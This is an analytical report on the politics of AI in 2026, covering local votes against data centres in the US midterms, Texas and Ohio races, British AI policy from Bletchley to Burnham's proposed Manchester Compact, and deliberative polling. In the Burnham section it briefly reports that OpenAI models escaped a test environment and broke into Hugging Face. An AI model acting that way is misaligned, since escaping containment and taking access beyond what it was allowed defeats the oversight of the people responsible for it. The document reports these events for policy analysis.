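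Some of the politicians whom Leading the Future helped have since taken positions its donors dislike. The network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules. McAdams, the Utah Democrat, won his seat and called for "federal guardrails". But the network doesn't need all its allies to agree with it, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, so the industry could stop a bill that most voters support if 41 senators opposed it.

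## Data centres and the American midterm elections of 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns voted directly on data centres, the buildings in which companies train and run AI models. All but one of these local votes went against the industry. The same day, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, and all three winners had taken a hard line on data centres, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes.

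### The visible part of AI

A data centre houses rows of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* calls the warehouse-sized ones "hyperscale" and links their spread largely to AI. Companies describe a data centre's size by the electricity it draws. Thirteen gigawatts would supply about 10 million homes, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*. On that basis, a 25-megawatt data centre uses about as much power as 19,000 homes, and a 1,000-megawatt one about as much as 770,000.

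Residents can observe and partly control the building of a data centre, but not how a company trains or tests an AI model. They can see the building site and read their electricity bills. Towns control zoning, and in Ohio's charter cities residents can petition for a vote on changing the charter. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began with citizens rather than officials.

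Politicians noticed the change in mood. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis showing that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Republican candidates were more negative than Democrats, even though President Trump kept defending the industry.

### 41 local votes

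The usual count is 41 data centre ballot measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. They varied a lot in strictness, as the examples below show. The Ohio results come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) and the Kansas measure from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

| Place | What the measure does | Vote for restriction |
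|---|---|---|
| Granville, Ohio | Bans all data centres | 82% |
| Defiance, Ohio | Bans data centres above 25 megawatts | 65% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Reverses the rezoning of more than 500 acres beside a proposed site, in four separate votes | At least 79% each |
| Perry, Ohio | Makes developers who want tax breaks post a bond for the jobs and revenue they promise | 87% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Requires a citywide vote on very large developments of any kind | 54.6% |
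| A community in Kansas | Bans data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years | Passed |

Some reports made the measures sound more uniform than they were. Capital B wrote that voters had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but that was not true of Perry or Grove City. Ohio also did not ban data centres statewide. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, wants a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts, but the proposal missed the 2026 ballot and the group is now trying for 2027. It had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000 valid ones, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

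Trackers also disagree about the total. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives 47, a figure from the Ohio Capital Journal. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 for the whole year. The totals differ partly because there is more than one way to count a measure. WVXU's list for Ohio, without the recalls of local officials, comes to 21 if Wilmington's four votes are counted separately and 18 if they are counted as one. None of the trackers found more than one win for the industry.

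That win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected mandatory public hearings for large industrial projects. The narrowest Ohio results were for similarly broad measures. Grove City's covered any very large development, and two townships approved zoning reviews for "higher-impact development" with 53% and 60% of the vote. The 11 Ohio bans aimed at data centres won an average of 73%. The comparison is rough because the places differ, but voters seem to have been keener to stop data centres than to slow industry in general.

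### Trenton's Issue 17

In Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, the property company Prologis was preparing the ground for a 250-megawatt data centre, and the city planned to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt one for Amazon. Neighbours collected signatures for a charter amendment, Issue 17, that would bar new data centres above 25 megawatts within the city limits. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) describes the campaign.

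Conserve Ohio helped with this amendment and nine similar ones. The version in nearby Piqua defines a data centre as buildings or infrastructure used mainly or only for "digital information services", and sets the limit by peak power demand, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). The 25-megawatt limit allows what most people would consider a normal data centre but blocks the giant campuses. Critics say the figure has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure, as The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes.

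Opponents of Issue 17, with money from Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, canvassed, ran ads and put up yard signs. They said the ban would deprive Trenton of economic opportunities. The city listed what residents would get from the data centres, including a year without the city's general property tax, 30% off YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for the schools. About 80% of voters chose the ban.

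This vote is better evidence than a poll would be of whether people stay opposed after hearing the other side's arguments. That side had money and a specific offer, and voters gave up something of their own by refusing it. Most AI polls ask about sacrifices by technology companies instead. But this was only one town, and some residents may not have believed the offer.

The vote blocked the Amazon plan but may not stop Prologis, which says the result does not affect its project. Nick Owens, a lawyer who co-founded Conserve Ohio, disagrees because Prologis has done only site work so far. The dispute is over "vested rights", which let a developer finish a project under the rules that applied when it began. Owens told WCPO that Ohio's courts have not settled when the developer of a project this large acquires those rights (*Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

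### Recalls in Piqua and Urbana

Piqua's voters also removed three of their city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, with at least 70% voting to remove each one. A year earlier, the commission had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on city land through an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings. WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026) quotes one voter who said the project felt as if it was "done sneakily". In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor.

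Data centres clearly affected how people voted in local elections, which AI issues rarely seem to have done before. But the complaint in Piqua was partly about procedure. Residents learned that their officials had hurried past the stage when people could object. In Eurajoki, Finland, by contrast, the council could refuse a nuclear waste store and took years to agree to one.

### How much data centres counted nationally

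In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports these figures but adds that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, about nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026). About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

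In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports for Newsweek on a panel where Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last, at 1%, when the firm asked what had driven people's vote. This is compatible with the exit polls, because a voter can call several issues crucial, but almost nobody picks AI when asked for the main one. The 56% who called AI crucial or major shows how many people cared about it, but is weak evidence of how many votes it changed.

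The AP also found that about a quarter of voters called AI crucial, but this probably isn't independent confirmation of NBC's 23%. The research company SSRS polled voters jointly for the AP, NBC and four other networks in 2025, as CBS News disclosed at the time, and it also worked on NBC's 2026 exit poll.

Figures on whether AI will harm society are also easy to mix up. About six in ten voters in the AP poll said AI would do more to hurt society than help it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of all adults in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post thought AI was bad for society. About two-thirds in the same poll opposed building new data centres, but that is a separate question. The best estimate of the share who think AI harms society is therefore close to 60%. Half of the adults in the October poll said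 AI was good for them personally, so many people must think it is good for them but bad for society.

### The reasons people gave

Survey researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) asked 1,000 American adults in August about a data centre in their community, and 65% were against it. They then asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment, especially to water supplies
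- 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise or the view
- 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills

If each person counts once, local and material complaints outnumbered distrust of AI by about four to one. The order was similar in a September poll of 1,503 likely voters by the New York Times and Siena University. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 32% of respondents named water or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI.

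Many observers nevertheless think data centres symbolise broader concerns. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said they represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", along with rising energy prices and the power of "Big Tech oligarchs". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said on the Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any specific thing AI had done.

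The exit polls offer some support for this. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). People also don't always know their own motives. Someone who already dislikes AI may be more bothered by a data centre's noise, and then tell a pollster that the noise is why they oppose it.

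On the other view, these were ordinary disputes about land. Wilmington's voters were deciding whether rural residential land should become industrial, which American towns have argued about for generations. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, objected to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents had, but said she did not oppose AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys also support the land-use view, because opposition to data centres rose while opinions about AI barely changed. General dislike of AI may help explain who opposes data centres, but it can't explain why opposition rose. More data centre proposals, higher utility bills and news from other towns are likelier causes.

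The evidence fits the land-use view better overall, though distrust of AI probably made voters less willing to put up with the nuisance. A survey experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would describe a proposed building to all respondents, with the same water use, power use and tax payments, but tell half that it was an AI data centre and half that it was a factory. They would then compare the level of opposition in each group.

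Voters were weighing real benefits and harms. Earlier in the year, CBS News found that more people expected a data centre to be good for local tax revenue than bad for it, so many opponents had recognised a benefit and decided it wasn't enough. The industry disputes some of the fears and says data centres use less water than many other industrial sites, but residents could compare such claims with their own bills and with what had happened in other towns. Retrospective voting works tolerably well for harms of this kind, but it doesn't help voters judge the risk of losing control of AI. In the few published answers that mention AI itself, people ask for regulation and proof of safety in general terms.

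### Greg Abbott changes his mind

In November 2025, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, called his state the epicentre of AI development. He had spent about a decade attracting businesses with tax breaks and light regulation. By July 2026 he was saying it was time to start "pushing back" against data centres in residential areas, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

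On 3 August, Abbott halted new connections to the Texas electricity grid and ordered an audit of proposed projects, covering their power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* reports that developers were by then asking to connect more than 400 gigawatts, roughly what the whole American South uses. Texas Public Radio dates the pause to September, probably because Abbott acted in stages. He also temporarily stopped the state from issuing air permits for data centres.

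Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, wanted him to call a special session of the legislature. He replied that fewer than 10% of the grid operators had answered the state's request for data, and compared legislating with so little data to doing a 100-piece puzzle with nine pieces. He also claimed, in CBS News' *Abbott says his data center pause in Texas is working*, that no new data centres were "coming on board". The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state had to switch off its automatic permit system.

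Hinojosa called the pause a ploy to protect his election chances. On 22 October, she promised to block all approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. She wants developers to pay for the power infrastructure they need and to stop using confidentiality agreements that hide projects from the public, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). She won, and takes office on 19 January as the first Democratic governor of Texas in more than three decades. She can probably extend the pause on her own authority, but Republicans still control the state senate, so she needs their votes to keep her other promises.

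Abbott had given voters much of what they wanted but got little visible credit for it. Voter suspicion of the kind in Gailmard and Patty's model of disaster prevention may help explain this. A governor who reverses himself three months before an election could be responding to new evidence or to the polls, and voters can't easily tell which. Voters who cared most about data centres also had another candidate who promised more.

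It is much harder to show that Abbott lost because of data centres. Inflation and the war in Iran hurt Republicans everywhere. Steinhauser thought an earlier and stronger position might have helped Abbott, but doubted it would have won him the election, given the size of his defeat. Abbott might also have lost by more without the pause.

### The Ohio Senate race

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in an ad and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had described data centres as an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

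The survey in The Conversation is the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats in general. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't establish that the opposition came first, since people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the candidates' complaints. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a local data centre, but they mostly voted Republican. In the Times/Siena poll, slightly more people trusted Republicans than Democrats on data centres, by 42% to 40%.

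Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election a referendum on Trump and the economy, and dismissed talk of a data centre election as "wish-casting". He is probably right about the main cause, but the two explanations overlap. A voter who blamed data centres for a high electricity bill could truthfully tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote.

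### Would stopping construction make AI safer?

Companies need enormous computing power to train advanced AI and run many copies of it. If loss of control is a serious danger within a few years, slower construction could give researchers and governments more time to prepare. Data centres are also easier to find and inspect than software, which makes them one of the few places where a government can physically restrict AI. The November results could affect enough construction to matter. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The Arizona Daily Star reports that half of all proposed additions could face stricter scrutiny under the Democrats who won governorships.

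However, analysts expect many projects to move to other states. In WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*, an industry representative has already questioned Ohio's attractiveness. Companies could also move projects abroad, though Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that do. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027.

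The three delayed developments amount to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts. A rough calculation assumes that computing capacity would otherwise double every year and that no projects move elsewhere. Blocking 6% of one year's additions would then set total capacity back by about 16 days. Blocking half of them would set it back by about five months, which is a meaningful delay if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right. But the governors have promised conditions and pauses, so five months is close to the most they could achieve, and projects that move would shorten the delay.

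The delay might also affect customers rather than the training of the most advanced models, because companies short of capacity can ration what they sell and keep training. Local limits also make existing data centres more valuable, as The National Law Review points out to developers, so the limits may strengthen the companies that built first.

Local bans therefore do little about catastrophic risk and mostly change where data centres are built. A lasting halt in several large states would do more, but only by giving people time to reduce the risk in other ways. Hinojosa's conditions for lifting her moratorium concern water, electricity, taxes and residents' consent. A developer could meet all of them and still train an untested model. To reduce the risk directly, a state would have to make approval depend on what the company does with the computers, which none of Ohio's 21 measures did.

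## Britain from the Bletchley summit to the Burnham government

In the United States, anger over data centres gave politicians a reason to act on AI. British leaders started earlier, with much less pressure from voters. Since 2023 they have hosted a world summit on AI safety, founded a well-funded research institute and promised a law on the most powerful models. By December 2026 they still hadn't introduced the law.

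### A summit few voters had asked for

The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Officials wrote in a paper for the summit that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, City AM's *No10* reported. But experts in the Government Office for Science thought such a threat "highly unlikely", partly because the AI would have to stop people switching it off.

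The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading AI companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Both the declaration and the testing agreement were voluntary. Sunak had said he wouldn't rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people didn't yet fully understand.

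The summit's most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak set up to do the testing. It needed money and scientists but no new law, and hardly anyone opposed it. Its budget is now about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the institute depends on companies' goodwill. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, a week after OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra.

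### One sentence in a manifesto

Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024, while his government was co-hosting a second AI summit in Seoul. AI hardly featured in the campaign. The economy, health and immigration led YouGov's regular tracker of the issues facing the country. AI wasn't among the tracker's options, so it can't measure how many people would have chosen AI, but the omission suggests that pollsters expected few to.

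The Conservatives fell to 121 seats. They had so many other problems that the result doesn't show whether any voters gave Sunak credit for Bletchley.

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour supporters later quoted this promise back to the party in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government repeated the intention in its first legislative programme but listed no AI bill. In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The Christian charity CARE noted that the Trump administration was pressing Britain to give American companies room to develop AI. The technology department answered that existing rules already regulated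 AI. Hansard records that when peers asked about AI legislation again in July 2026, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth.

In February 2025, the same week that Vance played down AI safety in Paris, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said the institute's scientists would not decide what counts as bias or look into freedom of speech (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He said they would still study weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. The institute's work on catastrophic risk therefore survived changes in both government and political fashion, perhaps because "security" sounded less like regulation than "safety" did.

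### Briefing legislators one by one

Ministers were in no hurry, so campaigners approached backbenchers. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, had no existing contacts when it began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its staff explained the risk of extinction in private meetings and then asked each politician to sign a public statement.

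ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the group's own aims. It notes that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called extinction risk a global priority, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign without asking for anything beyond the party's manifesto, and signing committed nobody to a ban.

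By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. About three staff held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who hadn't already supported the cause went on to sign. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than the rest, so the success rate might be lower across Parliament as a whole.

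Few constituents were demanding this. Subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list in Britain sent politicians about 10,000 emails, which led to only five to ten signatures, according to the assessment. Even if every email had gone to an MP, each MP would have received an average of about 15 over sixteen months. The politicians who signed were acting much as Burke thought representatives should, on a danger that most of their voters hadn't raised with them.

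MPs may also have been following each other. ControlAI reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that supporters began introducing colleagues, and that MPs found it easier to get involved once people they trusted had done so. Politicians, like voters, rely on shortcuts, and an MP who signed after one briefing may not have heard the best case on the other side.

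The campaign had much less access to ministers. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. As the assessment acknowledges, it is a minister's job to meet companies, and ControlAI chose to focus on Parliament. But a British government with a majority controls most of the Commons timetable, so persuading backbenchers is rarely enough to pass a law.

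Getting a government to propose a law can take far more support than ControlAI had, which was about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. From 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a climate law as part of Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign, and 412 MPs, or 64%, signed a motion in favour. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign's launch.

### A shutdown power and a ban

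The briefings did produce legislative proposals. On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and they could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

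Peers called for similar powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). That is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but it doesn't address the cases that ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, had in mind, which were attacks launched from British data centres and superintelligence under development in Britain. A domestic power would be useful in those cases, even if ministers never needed it.

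On 8 September, Sobel introduced a separate bill, also drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Nobody could be certain that a system met this definition until someone had built it. The bill would therefore also monitor and restrict "precursors", and its effect would depend on what counted as a precursor.

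Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill and seek a global treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At least four of them had signed the earlier statement, so some supporters of regulation in general were also willing to back an outright ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to make a case but guarantees no further debating time, and such bills seldom become law. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to go much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

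The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, made a more conventional demand in September. It called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risk. Its chair, Lord Alton, and another member, Sir Desmond Swayne, had both signed ControlAI's statement. The campaign could plausibly have influenced the committee through them, though the committee also took evidence for months, including from the AI minister in February (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

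ControlAI got superintelligence onto Parliament's agenda, bringing about two Lords debates and several proposals, but it hadn't changed a binding rule or won a vote on one.

### What changed for Burnham

Andy Burnham, formerly mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister in July 2026. The Economist noted that he had said almost nothing about AI before taking office. By late November he was calling AI the main purpose of Britain's year leading the G20.

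Events account for much of the change. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 9 September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, shortly after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence. Burnham faced questions in the Commons the same day. He accepted that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be "the source of solutions". He had already given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

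Less than two weeks later, at the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to put AI at the heart of its G20 presidency in 2027. His speech followed a meeting on AI that King Charles had convened the week before. He compared AI to the first industrial revolution in the north of England, when things got much worse for workers before they got better, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). The Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* describes the speech as part of his effort to rebuild Britain's diplomatic standing. As a new prime minister, he needed a subject for the summit he would host, and Britain's institute gave him some authority on AI.

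A cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and Burnham said it had used AI tools. In a letter the same month, the institute's scientists wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham quoted that conclusion to MPs.

Public opinion may have played some part. Burnham told the MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That was only his impression, and AI may be more prominent in Downing Street than in voters' minds. Half of Britons wanted a pause in a September Public First poll, but the question didn't measure salience. The hacking incidents and the advice from his own scientists are enough to explain why Burnham changed his position.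 ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before he arrived, but had not obtained a bill.

### Human control and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons' select committees question the prime minister. He said that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

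- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The rules on disclosure and independent checks are the most practical, because an inspector can establish whether a company reported an incident or gave an evaluator access. Human control is harder to turn into a rule. In the same letter, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work for much more capable systems. If so, a company could do its best and still be unable to prove that it would keep control of its next model. The published outline doesn't specify whether that company would have to stop.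 Requiring it to stop would be close to a conditional ban, but without that requirement the principle of human control would remain an aspiration.

If the tasks AI can complete keep doubling in length every four months, they will be about eight times as long by the Manchester summit. The AI Futures Project's forecast for automated AI researchers also falls in 2027. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the summit before acting. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, but they will be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia.

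Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. It creates no duties for companies, but it could settle disagreements that had slowed the government. In October, Breese (2026) had written in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

### Principles before a bill

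When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable. Ten days before he answered the MPs, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee.

There is a serious case for this order. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, and a British law can't control what they do in their own countries. The institute's access to unreleased models depends on cooperation that a strict law might endanger. Burnham also has in mind the G20's response to the financial crash of 2008, when small working groups agreed on principles that each member then put into effect. Governments did write tougher banking rules into national law, but voters were demanding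 action because banks had already failed at taxpayers' expense. The Manchester Compact would have to work without that pressure from voters.

The main obstacle is President Trump, who told the same UN meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A week later he signed the White House accord, which includes outside audits, so he might accept some of Burnham's third guardrail. He is less likely to accept the second, because the accord has companies report to their own boards rather than to governments or the public.

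More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed an initiative on global rules led by Norway and Finland. Britain didn't join. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister who had called for a treaty, called these countries Britain's "natural allies". Burnham replied that the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. He was passing up an available agreement for a possible one that included the United States and China. This makes sense only if the larger agreement has a reasonable chance, since any G20 member can hold up a consensus.

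Britain has also legislated first, on embryo research. In the Hansard debate *Superintelligent AI*, a peer recalled that the Warnock committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when researchers could keep them alive for only two days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries later adopted it. Embryo research was easier to regulate than AI because no country feared losing a war or an economic race by stopping at 14 days, but the case shows that a country can set an international standard by legislating first.

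### Freedom to act or freedom to delay

Low public interest in AI could help a prime minister who wants to act on it, because few voters would object and the government could follow expert advice without waiting for a crisis. It could equally explain why so little of the action taken is binding. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on subjects voters ignore, because they have expertise and access to politicians, who have little to gain by opposing them.

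| British measure | Can the government compel AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration and testing agreement, 2023 | No, both are voluntary |
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | No, companies decide what to share |
| Labour's promise of binding regulation, 2024 | No, ministers have introduced no bill |
| Crime and Policing Act, 2026 | Yes, on chatbots, if ministers use their new powers |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Yes, on some AI security matters, if it passes |
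| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | No, unless countries write it into law |

The record supports both explanations, for different kinds of action. Sunak could found an institute without public demand because it cost companies nothing and needed no law. That was worth doing, since three years later the institute supplied the warning that Burnham took to Parliament. A binding law means a fight with the industry and perhaps with Washington, and ministers found it easier to delay one because few voters treated the issue as a priority. Labour has left its manifesto promise unfulfilled for more than two years, with no sign that this has lost it votes.

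Chatbots make a useful comparison with loss of control because the harm is easier to see. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that in March 2026 the Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, after a report that eight of ten chatbots were willing to help plan shootings. Ministers opposed that amendment but took powers of their own to bring unregulated chatbots under online safety rules, moving from promise to statute much faster than on loss of control. But the two cases also differ in other ways, since Britain already had an online safety law to extend, and it is easier to test whether a chatbot gives advice on an attack than whether a future system would escape control.

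Attention to AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, which offers a rough test of whether low salience had been holding ministers back. If it had, they should have become more willing to legislate, and to some extent they did. Officials threatened AI companies with a law on transparency in September, and on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, which is probably the same clause.

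That clause would give Britain a legal means of examining a model whose developer would rather not share it, which the country has lacked since Bletchley. But the hacking incidents that drew public attention also alarmed ministers directly, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether public attention or ministers' own alarm mattered more. Ministers also didn't emphasise the clause in public. Burnham's office focused its 30 November announcement on the Manchester Compact and didn't mention the inspection power, although the power could take effect sooner than the Compact and wouldn't need President Trump's agreement.

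## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on climate and AI

Ministers who act on AI without much pressure from voters can't easily tell what those voters would accept if they studied the subject. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are designed to show this by giving a small group of ordinary people time to study it, which other voters lack. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Ideally, a control group completes only the surveys. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and write recommendations. The best experiment so far was about climate policy. The AI panels are mostly smaller and have mainly considered everyday uses.

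### America in One Room

In September 2021, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, held a national deliberative poll called America in One Room: Climate and Energy. The survey organisation NORC drew two separate samples from the same national panel, 962 people to deliberate and 661 to serve as controls. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. In early August, both groups answered 72 questions on climate and energy policy.
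2. The 962 participants received briefings with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They met by video in 104 groups of about ten and worked through the proposals.
4. Each group chose its two most important questions and put them to panels of experts with differing views.
5. Both groups answered the questions again in late September, and a third time in October 2022.

Software moderated the discussions. It gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompted people who had said little and intervened when someone was abusive. The group voted on whether it had covered the arguments and could move on.

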